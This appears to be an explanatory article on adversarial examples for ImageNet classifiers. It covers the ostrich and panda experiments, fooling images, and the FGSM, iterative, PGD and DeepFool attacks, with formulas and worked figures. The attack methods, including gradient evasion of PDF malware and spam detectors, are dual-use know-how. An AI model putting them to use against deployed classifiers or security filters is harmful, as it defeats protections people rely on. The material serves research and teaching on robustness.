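# Adversarial examples in ImageNet classifiers and why these networks are so easily fooled

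## The ImageNet 2012 task and how its classifiers decide

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still sees the original object. Researchers first described such images for neural networks in 2013, and soon they were commonly studying them in networks that sort photographs into the thousand classes of the ImageNet 2012 dataset. The best of these networks now agree with the dataset's label on about nine photographs in ten. Yet a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can make a network with ordinary training give a wrong class with near certainty. Researchers still disagree about why this is so easy, and understanding their disagreement requires knowing what task the networks learned and how they get from pixels to an answer.

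### The dataset and its rules

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs from the web, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building in 2007. From 2010 to 2017 the project ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The 2012 classification data, also known as ILSVRC 2012 or ImageNet-1K, consist of 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The thousand classes include barbershops, computer mice and species of snake, and 120 of them are breeds of dog. A network that scores well therefore has to tell terrier breeds apart by small differences in coat and muzzle.

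Each image has one label. Top-1 error is the share of images whose label is not the network's most probable class. Top-5 error is the share whose label is not among the network's five most probable classes. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error because a photograph may show several objects, but its label names only one.

The organisers kept the same classification data after 2012 and did not publish the test labels, so researchers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Anyone can therefore compare a network from 2026 with one from 2012 on the same photographs, which probably explains much of why the dataset is still in use. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls top-1 accuracy on this set the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and notes that most researchers still use the original labels.

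They also found that about 12% of the 2012 labels were wrong, after seven trained annotators rechecked the validation images with suggestions from several AI models. That includes the 3.8% of images with no object from any of the thousand classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. In one case the 2012 label is "pier" where the annotators saw a suspension bridge and a cliff, so a network that answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong. The strongest network they tested, EVA-02, matched 91.3% of the original labels on the images that do show a listed class, and the corrected labels raised its score by only 0.05 points. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that also takes images, gained about five points. A plausible explanation is that networks trained on ImageNet learn the labellers' habits along with the objects. These label errors cannot explain adversarial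 examples, which turn right answers into wrong ones, but they do make 100% on the original labels a strange goal.

The 2012 result made the contest important well beyond its own field. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported a top-5 error of 15.3% for their winning entry, now known as AlexNet. The runner-up, whose classifiers used hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the wider ImageNet collection. Five networks without that extra data reached 16.4%, and a single network reached 18.2%, still far below the runner-up's error. By 2015 the winning error had fallen to 3.57%, below the 5.1% that the researcher Andrej Karpathy scored when he took the test himself after practising on the classes.

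### From pixels to a class

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At every position the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values under them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. This layer has 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep, and after training they respond to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. The network then sets negative results to zero and, after some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which is called pooling. The second layer applies its own filters to these results and so detects combinations of the first layer's patterns. The five convolutional layers are followed by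 three "fully connected" ones, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. Training sets all of the network's roughly 60 million weights. Later networks are deeper, and some replace the sliding filters altogether, but they also end with one score for each of the thousand classes.

Before a network classifies a photograph of a Sealyham terrier, a small white dog whose breed is one of the classes, software shrinks the photograph and cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The network's only input is these 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. It often helps to think of the photograph as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and of a perturbation (the change that an attacker adds, pixel by pixel) as a step away from that point.

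From these numbers the network computes 1,000 logits, one raw score per class, which may be positive or negative. Write them z₁ to z₁₀₀₀. The softmax function converts them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀))

The exponential makes all the probabilities positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence.

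Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all thousand leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose the 999 other classes have equal logits. If the Sealyham's logit is 7 higher than theirs, the confidence is about 52%. Raising it by another three units increases the confidence to about 96%. That figure means that "Sealyham terrier" is well ahead of the other classes on the list, not that the picture is a very good likeness of a Sealyham.

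A classifier's probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so it cannot output "none of these" and gives even television static a label. Some validation images show none of the thousand classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) describe one such image, which shows a fish called a Denison barb but has been labelled "electric ray" since 2012. They examined 2,597 validation images that the re-annotation had left without a class. They confirmed that 655 were outside the list, found a listed class for 962, and could not settle the other 980.

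They then tested whether an added detector, using the network's confidence or its internal activity, could identify images that belong to none of the classes. They set each detector to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. No combination of network and detector they tried rejected even half of the 655 images from outside the classes. These are hard cases, many of them close relatives of the class on the label, so we should not expect the same failure rate on arbitrary pictures. Still, high confidence is weak evidence that an image belongs to any of the classes.

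### Changing the weights and changing the pixels

Training needs a number for how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for an image x with correct class y is

L = −log p_y

with the natural logarithm. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all thousand classes has a loss of 6.9. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet to maximise the average log-probability of the correct label, which amounts to minimising this loss.

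The backpropagation algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. Training then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet trained on batches of 128 images and made about 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

But the loss depends on the pixels as well as on the weights. The same backward calculation, carried one step further, gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 pixel values. Together these derivatives form the input gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest. Leaving out refinements, the two procedures differ in what moves and in one sign:

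- Training: w ← w − η ∇_w L, with the images fixed, so that the loss falls.
- Attack: x ← x + α ∇_x L, with the weights fixed, so that the loss rises.

Here w are the weights, and η and α are small step sizes. For a small enough perturbation δ, the new loss is roughly L(x) + ∇_x L · δ, where the dot means multiplying each pixel's derivative by that pixel's change and adding up all 150,528 products.

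Attacking a classifier is much easier than training one. Training has to find one set of weights that works for more than a million images, while an attacker only has to find pixels that fool fixed weights on a single image. Each step of the attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, which takes a fraction of a second on modern hardware.

### How to measure a perturbation

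An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a photograph of something else, so researchers set a maximum perturbation size, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). They measure the size with a norm, and most work on ImageNet uses one of two norms.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 4/255 means that each of the 150,528 values may move up or down by at most 4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The limit is written as a fraction because programs usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, where 4 levels are about 0.0157.

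The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, in other words ordinary straight-line distance in pixel space. The two are easy to convert at the extreme. If every value moves by the full 4 levels, the L2 norm is

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1

and any other perturbation within the L-infinity budget has a smaller L2 norm. The reverse does not hold. An L2 budget of 6.1 also permits a change that leaves nearly the whole picture alone and moves 37 values all the way from 0 to 255, enough to turn a dozen black pixels white. The first kind of change is a faint film over everything and the second a scatter of bright specks, although their L2 norms are about equal. Neither norm is a measure of what people notice. They are convenient stand-ins, and a budget means little until one knows which norm it uses and on what scale.

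The maximum L2 norm for a given budget also depends on image size. CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset often used for experiments that would take too much compute on ImageNet, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. A budget of 4/255 on these images corresponds to an L2 norm of at most 0.87, so an L2 figure from one dataset can't be applied directly to the other.

### Kinds of attack, and two kinds of accuracy

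An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. In practice, the attacker raises the loss for the correct label until another class scores highest. A targeted attack aims for one wrong class chosen in advance, such as "barbershop" for the Sealyham terrier, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. Targeted attacks are harder, and the gap is wider on ImageNet than these definitions suggest because so many of its classes are dog breeds. An untargeted attack on the Sealyham may succeed by changing its label to another terrier, which is a mistake many people would make and a less serious error than "barbershop".

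Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker who has the network's weights (the "white-box" setting) can compute the input gradient exactly. Without the weights (the "black-box" setting), there are two main methods. The attacker can send the network many slightly different images and work out from its outputs which changes help, or build the adversarial example on a different network whose weights are available and hope that it also works on the intended one. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial example built on one network works on another.

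Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a network classifies 76 of 100 images correctly, and an untargeted attack at 4/255 changes its answer on 70 of those 76. Its clean accuracy is 76%, and its robust accuracy under that attack is 6%. The robust accuracy of an undefended classifier, which is trained in the ordinary way with no protection against attacks, can fall close to zero. The best-known attempt to narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from newly attacked images at each step.

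Robust accuracy is meant to be the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget fools the network. Nobody can try every perturbation in 150,528 dimensions, so researchers estimate it with an attack, which may miss some perturbations that work. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a better attack on the same network, at the same budget, can lower it.

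## The first discoveries, 2013 to 2015

People were fooling classifiers on purpose long before anyone tried it on ImageNet. Spammers added innocent words to their messages to get past filters, and in *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a spam filter and an opponent who knows exactly how it works. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight for or against spam and adds up the weights. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one test collection. When the simulated spammer added up to 20 words per message, choosing those the filter weighted most heavily toward legitimate mail, it missed all 481. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that a real spammer would not have perfect knowledge of the filter, and gave methods for learning enough about a simple filter to attack it.

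In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradients instead of a ranked list of words. Their attack lowers the classifier's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the total change to the input within a fixed limit. The main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in a file's structure. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear version of the detector. An attacker who could not see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files labelled with the detector's own answers. Small neural networks seemed much harder to fool because their output was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. The attack worked much better when Biggio and colleagues added a term that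 pulled each file towards legitimate ones.

The same paper includes a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack made a linear classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. The limit on the total change to the image was equivalent to turning about 20 of its 784 pixels from black to white.

Accounts differ on when the field began. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that it began in 2014, and point to a 2007 workshop on the subject. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still begins with the 2014 paper on deep networks, which first appeared online in late 2013. That paper introduced changes to ordinary photographs that nobody could see but that fooled an otherwise very good classifier. In a doctored spam message, by contrast, the reader can see the extra words. Goodfellow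 (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, suggests that the classifier's quality mattered because mistakes were the norm in machine learning until about 2013, so few researchers were interested in one more way of causing them.

### The ostrich experiment

Christian Szegedy and six colleagues wrote *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Ian Goodfellow, one of the six, coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. The work predates the paper, and Goodfellow has an e-mail about it from 2012.

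Szegedy and colleagues posed the attack as a minimisation. Take an image x with m pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and choose a wrong label l. Writing f(x) for the network's answer, find the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The goal of this targeted attack is to find the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that makes the network output the label l while keeping every pixel value within the valid range.

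Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a large network. The condition f(x + r) = l is either met or not, and gives no hint of which way to move when it is not. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the training loss for the label l, which falls smoothly as the network comes closer to answering l:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets the penalty for changing the image. If c is very large, the best solution leaves the photograph unchanged, so the label stays correct. If c is very small, the label changes, but the perturbation may be much larger than necessary. The method solves the problem for a series of values of c to find the smallest perturbation that produces the label l.

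For each value of c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. L-BFGS follows the gradient, as in the simple attack described earlier, but it also uses its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. The "box" constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), this procedure would find the smallest perturbation that works. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the perturbation it finds may be larger.

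They tried this on several networks, including digit classifiers and AlexNet, and reported that they always found a misclassified image very close to the original. For AlexNet they printed a set of photographs, one of them of a school bus, next to their altered copies. AlexNet classified every original correctly and labelled every altered copy "ostrich". The two versions look the same, and the difference is visible only in a third picture that magnifies it ten times.

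Over 64 such examples the average distortion was 0.0065. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / m )

where x′ is the altered image. On the scale of 0 to 255 this is 0.0065 × 255 ≈ 1.7 grey levels. For an image of 150,528 values it corresponds to an L2 norm of about 388 × 0.0065 ≈ 2.5, less than half that of the faint film that moves every value by 4 levels. Since 1.7 is an average, some pixels in these images changed by more and many by less.

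These are strong results for a targeted attack, because an ostrich looks nothing like a school bus. The sample was only 64 images, but the method worked on all of them, which is enough to show that the weakness is common. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many altered images fooled networks other than the one they were made for.

### How far the layers can stretch a small change

To see where such sensitivity might come from, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a difference between two inputs. If two inputs to a layer differ by a vector of length d, the layer's outputs differ by at most L × d, where L depends on the layer's weights. For a fully connected layer, L is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Setting negative results to zero never increases a difference,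 so that step does not raise the bound.

They calculated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. A difference passes through all eight layers in turn, so the bounds multiply:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000

A change of length d in the image can therefore change the logits by a vector of length up to 790,000 × d.

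If the product were 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2.5 could change the logits by at most 2.5 in L2 norm, and the gap between any two of them by at most √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5. If "Sealyham terrier" led every other class by 7, no perturbation of that size could change the answer. This proof would cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet. With a product of 790,000, the same reasoning guarantees that a lead of 7 is safe only against perturbations with a norm below about six millionths, far less than a change of one grey level in one pixel.

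As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a small bound guarantees that a network has no adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that it has them. Each layer stretches a difference by its maximum factor only when the difference points in that layer's most sensitive direction. For the whole network to stretch a difference 790,000 times, the most stretched output of the first layer would have to lie exactly along the most sensitive direction of the second, and so on through all eight. Nothing in training aligns these directions, so the true factor is probably much smaller. The bounds show only that AlexNet's construction does nothing to prevent adversarial examples. The evidence that it has them is the altered images it classified as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training.

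### Rare but dense pockets

The altered photographs that AlexNet classified as ostriches also made it puzzling that the network does well on new photographs. If misclassified images lie so close to every photograph, one would expect some test images to be among them by chance.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable yet present near almost every image. They compared them to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two points on a line, but a point picked at random has zero probability of being one. Similarly, a random photograph would almost never land in a pocket, but a targeted search would find one near almost any photograph.

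Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a small fraction of that strength reduced its accuracy to zero. The failures evidently depend on which change an attacker makes, not just on how strong it is.

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), an early reaction, found the results less surprising. Even ten million training images leave big gaps around each one, and training rewards a network for generalising to more images of the same kind, not for behaving smoothly within those gaps. On this view, the network is doing what its designers trained it to do. That seems right but incomplete, since it explains why a network can go wrong close to a photograph but not why it does so every time.

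The pockets idea, which never had more than indirect evidence behind it, does not easily explain why some altered images fool several networks. If each network had its own scattering of tiny pockets, an image in one network's pocket should rarely fall into another's. Goodfellow, who had helped to write the 2013 paper, soon rejected the idea together with Szegedy himself. They and Jonathon Shlens took a handwritten 4, moved it steadily along one adversarial direction, and recorded the logits of a network trained on MNIST. The wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line, whereas pockets as fine as the rational numbers should have broken it up. This result counts against fine pockets, but it covers only one direction for one digit, so it leaves open what the surroundings of an ImageNet photograph look like.

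### The panda

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015), which first appeared in December 2014, contains the best-known picture in the field. It starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network than AlexNet, classified as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Next to it is a square of coloured static, which the network labelled "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. Adding 0.007 times the static to the photograph produces what looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

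The attack computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one backward pass, while L-BFGS needs many. The attack was also untargeted, meaning that it pushed the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon", which became the top prediction. The paper presents the attack's success as evidence that networks behave too much like linear functions, since a single straight step would not work well against a highly nonlinear function.

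The 0.007 is measured on the scale of GoogLeNet's own inputs, where it is the size of the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, or one grey level. A reader who assumed a scale of 0 to 1 would take it for 1.8 grey levels. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, later explained that the change was made to 32-bit numbers and is too small to alter the 8-bit picture in print. The two pandas on the page are therefore the same picture. Saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would presumably remove the alteration and restore the panda label. The network was still fooled, but an attacker who has to send a file would need a slightly larger change.

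The network was initially only 57.7% confident in "panda", so the attack did not have a very large lead to overcome. Its 99.3% confidence in the wrong answer is more striking, because it is far higher than its earlier confidence in the right one.

The panda is a single image, and the paper's error rates come from smaller datasets. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the one-step attack gave these results:

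- A softmax classifier, which computes its logits directly from the pixels with no layers in between, got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%.
- A maxout network, a type of multi-layer network that was among the best on MNIST at the time, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes.

A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel shift by 64 grey levels, which is a visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images with a budget of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values. These percentages don't measure how often the attack would have succeeded on ImageNet with a change of one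 grey level.

### Images of nothing

An adversarial example starts from a real photograph and stays close to it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) dropped both conditions and searched for images that a network labels with high confidence. They had hoped the images would be recognisable, but found ones that resemble nothing, which they called fooling images.

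Their network was a copy of AlexNet with a top-1 error of 42.6%. They produced the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's confidences and not its gradients. The algorithm stores, for each of the thousand classes, the image that has so far received the highest confidence for that class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, makes a random change, and runs the network on the result. If the new image receives a higher confidence for any class than the image stored there, it replaces that image. A changed version of an image stored for a lizard class can therefore become the stored image for remote control, even if the original received low confidence as a lizard.

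What an evolutionary algorithm finds depends heavily on how it encodes images, and Nguyen and colleagues tried two encodings. The direct encoding stores three numbers for each of the 256 by 256 pixels. Evolution starts from random static and changes the numbers independently, so the images still look like static. The indirect encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which uses simple functions such as sines and bell curves to turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour. A sine of the vertical position gives stripes, and a bell curve of the horizontal position gives left-right symmetry. A single change to the CPPN can alter the whole picture.

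With the direct encoding, AlexNet's median confidence across the thousand classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. With the CPPN encoding, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's median confidence on the real validation photographs as 60.3% overall and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so the network was typically as confident about the CPPN images as about photographs it got right.

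The patterns share some features with the objects the network labels them as. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons. People who know the label can often see what the network responded to, though they would not have guessed the label from the image. Many images repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that the network relies more on local details than on an object's overall shape. A classifier that had learned the whole shape of a remote control should have become less confident as the rows of buttons multiplied, because a real one does not have so many.

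Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake. One possible explanation is that the network had more training on them and learned to recognize them better. Another is the softmax function, which could have this effect even if the network had not learned these classes well. For high confidence in "Japanese spaniel", an image must raise that logit without also raising the logit for "Blenheim spaniel", and an evolutionary search rarely finds such an image. Nguyen and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations.

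Some of the images fooled more than one network. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the top label for about 64% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave that label at least 99% confidence for only about 6%. Agreement fell to about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. When the outputs of three networks were averaged, evolution still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

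Nguyen and colleagues argued that these results occur because training only requires a classifier to draw boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide up the entire space of possible images, nearly all of which look nothing like photographs. The region that the network labels "starfish" may be vastly larger than the part that contains pictures of starfish, so an image can lie deep inside the region and still be far from any real picture of a starfish.

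### Retraining with an extra class

If the trouble is that a network must choose one of a thousand classes, an obvious remedy is to add a class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added this 1,001st class, filled it with 9,000 CPPN images that had fooled the first network, and trained a new network on the enlarged dataset. The remedy worked only when the extra class had many more images than the roughly 1,300 training images in an ordinary ImageNet class.

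With the larger class, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% in a second run of the evolution on the new network. Accuracy on the real validation photographs did not change.

The same remedy failed on MNIST. They trained 15 networks in sequence, each on the fooling images evolved for all the earlier ones as well as the original data. By the end, a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to between 70% and 80% for two of the networks, but it recovered and was 99.15% for the last one.

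Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the ImageNet network resisted fooling better because it could learn to recognise the style of CPPN images, which look very different from photographs but not so different from pen strokes. They checked this with 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures by selecting the ones they like. Many of these images show recognisable things, and the retrained network had seen none of them. It put 45 of the 70 into the class for fooling images. So it had learned to detect CPPN images, which protects it against them, but there is little reason to expect the protection to extend to images made in another way.

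They also made images by starting from the average of all ImageNet images plus a little noise and following the gradient that increased one class's probability. The original AlexNet classified these images with 99.99% confidence as well. They look quite different from the evolved images.

### Whether random noise is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix to "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" that evolving images to fool a network was "overkill (or perhaps only needed on ImageNet)". They fed random noise to small networks and counted an error whenever the network gave any class a probability above 50%. On 10,000 noise images, their maxout network for MNIST made an error 98.35% of the time, with an average confidence of 92.8%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 93.4% and 84.4%. A softmax classifier with no hidden layers also failed on most of the noise, so depth was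 not the cause. They concluded that the stripes and grids in the evolved images came from the CPPN encoding and were not necessary for fooling a network.

The reply is convincing about small networks, but it addresses a somewhat easier problem. Nguyen and colleagues wanted an image for every class, and the networks assign noise to only a few classes. The MNIST network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled about half of its false positives "frog" and none "airplane". To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise. This succeeded in 75.3% of tries on average over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and in 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest. They warned that the success rate might be lower on datasets with more classes.

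Nguyen and colleagues used a direct encoding that started from static, and 20,000 generations of random changes did not reach high confidence for most ImageNet classes. They did reach high confidence by following the gradient for the classes they tried. Fooling images for a chosen ImageNet class therefore seem to be rare among random images but easy to find with a gradient, much as adversarial examples are rare among random perturbations of a photograph.

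The failure rates for random noise and the one-step attack all come from MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the start of 2015, the evidence from altered ImageNet photographs consisted of the images misclassified as ostriches and the panda misclassified as a gibbon. None of these papers reported how many of the 50,000 validation images kept their labels under an attack with a fixed limit on the size of the change.

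## How small a change is enough

Late in 2015, researchers began to measure how small a change is enough to fool ImageNet classifiers. Some set a limit on the size of the change and counted how many correctly classified photographs could be misclassified within it. Others searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's label for each photograph, then averaged the sizes. These measurements require different attacks, which vary so much in strength that the same network can look fairly resistant to one and not at all resistant to another.

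### One step of a fixed size

The attack that turned the panda into a gibbon is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L)

where "sign" replaces each pixel value's derivative with +1 or −1. If the loss were exactly linear, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity budget would raise it more. Each pixel value can add at most ε times the size of its own derivative, and it adds exactly that much by moving the full ε in the right direction.

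A picture of four pixels is enough to see it work. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "Sealyham terrier" and "barbershop", and the terrier's logit leads by

d = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 4x₄

For the pixel values (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3) the lead is 1.8 − 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.6, which the softmax function converts to 65% confidence in the terrier. The loss rises as the lead shrinks, so the attack lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. With ε = 0.1 the new picture is (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4), and the lead becomes 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.4. The classifier now labels the picture "barbershop" with 60% confidence. Each pixel changed by only 0.1, but all four changes reduced the lead, so it fell by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 4) = 1.

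One step can sharply reduce a real network's accuracy. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, ran the untargeted attack on the ImageNet validation set with ε = 1. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 54.6% to 4.4%. Two deeper networks did little better, with VGG16 falling from 68.2% to 8.6% and ResNet18 from 66.3% to 4.4%. The paper does not give the scale of ε, but ε = 1 almost certainly means one grey level out of 255. On a scale of 0 to 1, a step of 1 would push every pixel value to one end of its range and erase the photograph, and AlexNet could then hardly have kept the correct label among its top five for 23% of the images, as it did.

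The same attack was less effective on Inception v3, a more accurate network. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a top-1 error of 63% to 69% for maximum changes of 2/255 to 32/255 per pixel value. About a third of the images were therefore still classified correctly even when every value moved by 32 levels, which is a visible change.

A larger step probably helps so little because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original photograph, so a long step can pass through the region of a wrong class and out the other side. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took 1,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly and searched for the best step size for each one. A single step of that size changed the label every time, and the average size was about one grey level.

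### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇_x L(xₜ)))

After each step, the clip operation takes any pixel value that differs from the original photograph by more than ε and sets it back to the limit. "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" used steps of one grey level, with 20 steps for an ε of 16/255 but only two or three for 2/255.

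They also ran a targeted version, which lowers the loss for the class that the network gives the lowest probability for the photograph, so the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus. The table gives Inception v3's top-1 accuracy on the validation images, which was about 78% before any attack.

| Attack on Inception v3 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
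| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

With changes limited to 4 grey levels per value, as in the last row, an ordinary Inception v3 classifies at most about one image in eighteen correctly.

The middle row (16/255) is stranger because the attack that should have been easier did worse. Pushing images away from their correct class left 25.9% of them correctly classified, while pushing them towards a particular wrong class left 0.7%. Under the first attack, the network's top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, only slightly higher than its top-1 accuracy. So the attack nearly always either drove the correct label out of the top five or left it in first place, which suggests that on about a quarter of the images the gradient provided no useful direction. Anyone who had run only that attack would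 have greatly overestimated the network's robust accuracy.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed, has become the standard iterated attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇_x L(xₜ)))

Here Π is a projection, which moves the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For the L-infinity norm, this is the same clipping as before. For an L2 budget, it scales down the whole perturbation until it fits. The important difference from the basic iterative method is that the attack starts from a random position inside the budget instead of the photograph itself. If the first run gets stuck, the attacker can start again elsewhere and keep the most damaging result. Durgule's tests on Fashion-MNIST, a small dataset of clothing pictures, used three random starts and 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. The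 loss had stopped rising before the last step.

### The smallest change that works

The attacks so far have a budget and try to do as much damage as they can within it. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, looks for the shortest way out of the correct class. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is exact. If the sign of f(x) = w · x + b decides the class, the nearest point where the decision changes lies straight along w:

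r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the four-pixel example, f(x) is 0.6 and ‖w‖₂² is 4 + 9 + 1 + 16 = 30, so DeepFool's perturbation r is −0.02 times the weights, or (−0.04, 0.06, −0.02, 0.08). Its L2 norm is 0.110. The smallest gradient-sign step that reaches the boundary changes every pixel by 0.06 and has an L2 norm of 0.12. Each method therefore gives the smaller perturbation by its own measure, which is the L2 norm for DeepFool and the largest change to any pixel for the gradient-sign step.

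A real network is not linear and has many boundaries, so DeepFool works in rounds:

1. For every other class k, compute how far its logit lies behind that of the current class, and the gradient of that difference.
2. Divide the first by the length of the second, which estimates the distance to the boundary with class k.
3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, and repeat from there until the label changes.

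Enlarging the final perturbation by 2% pushes the image across the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three rounds were usually enough, and that an ImageNet photograph took less than a second on a modest graphics card. The method finds a small perturbation, but not necessarily the smallest.

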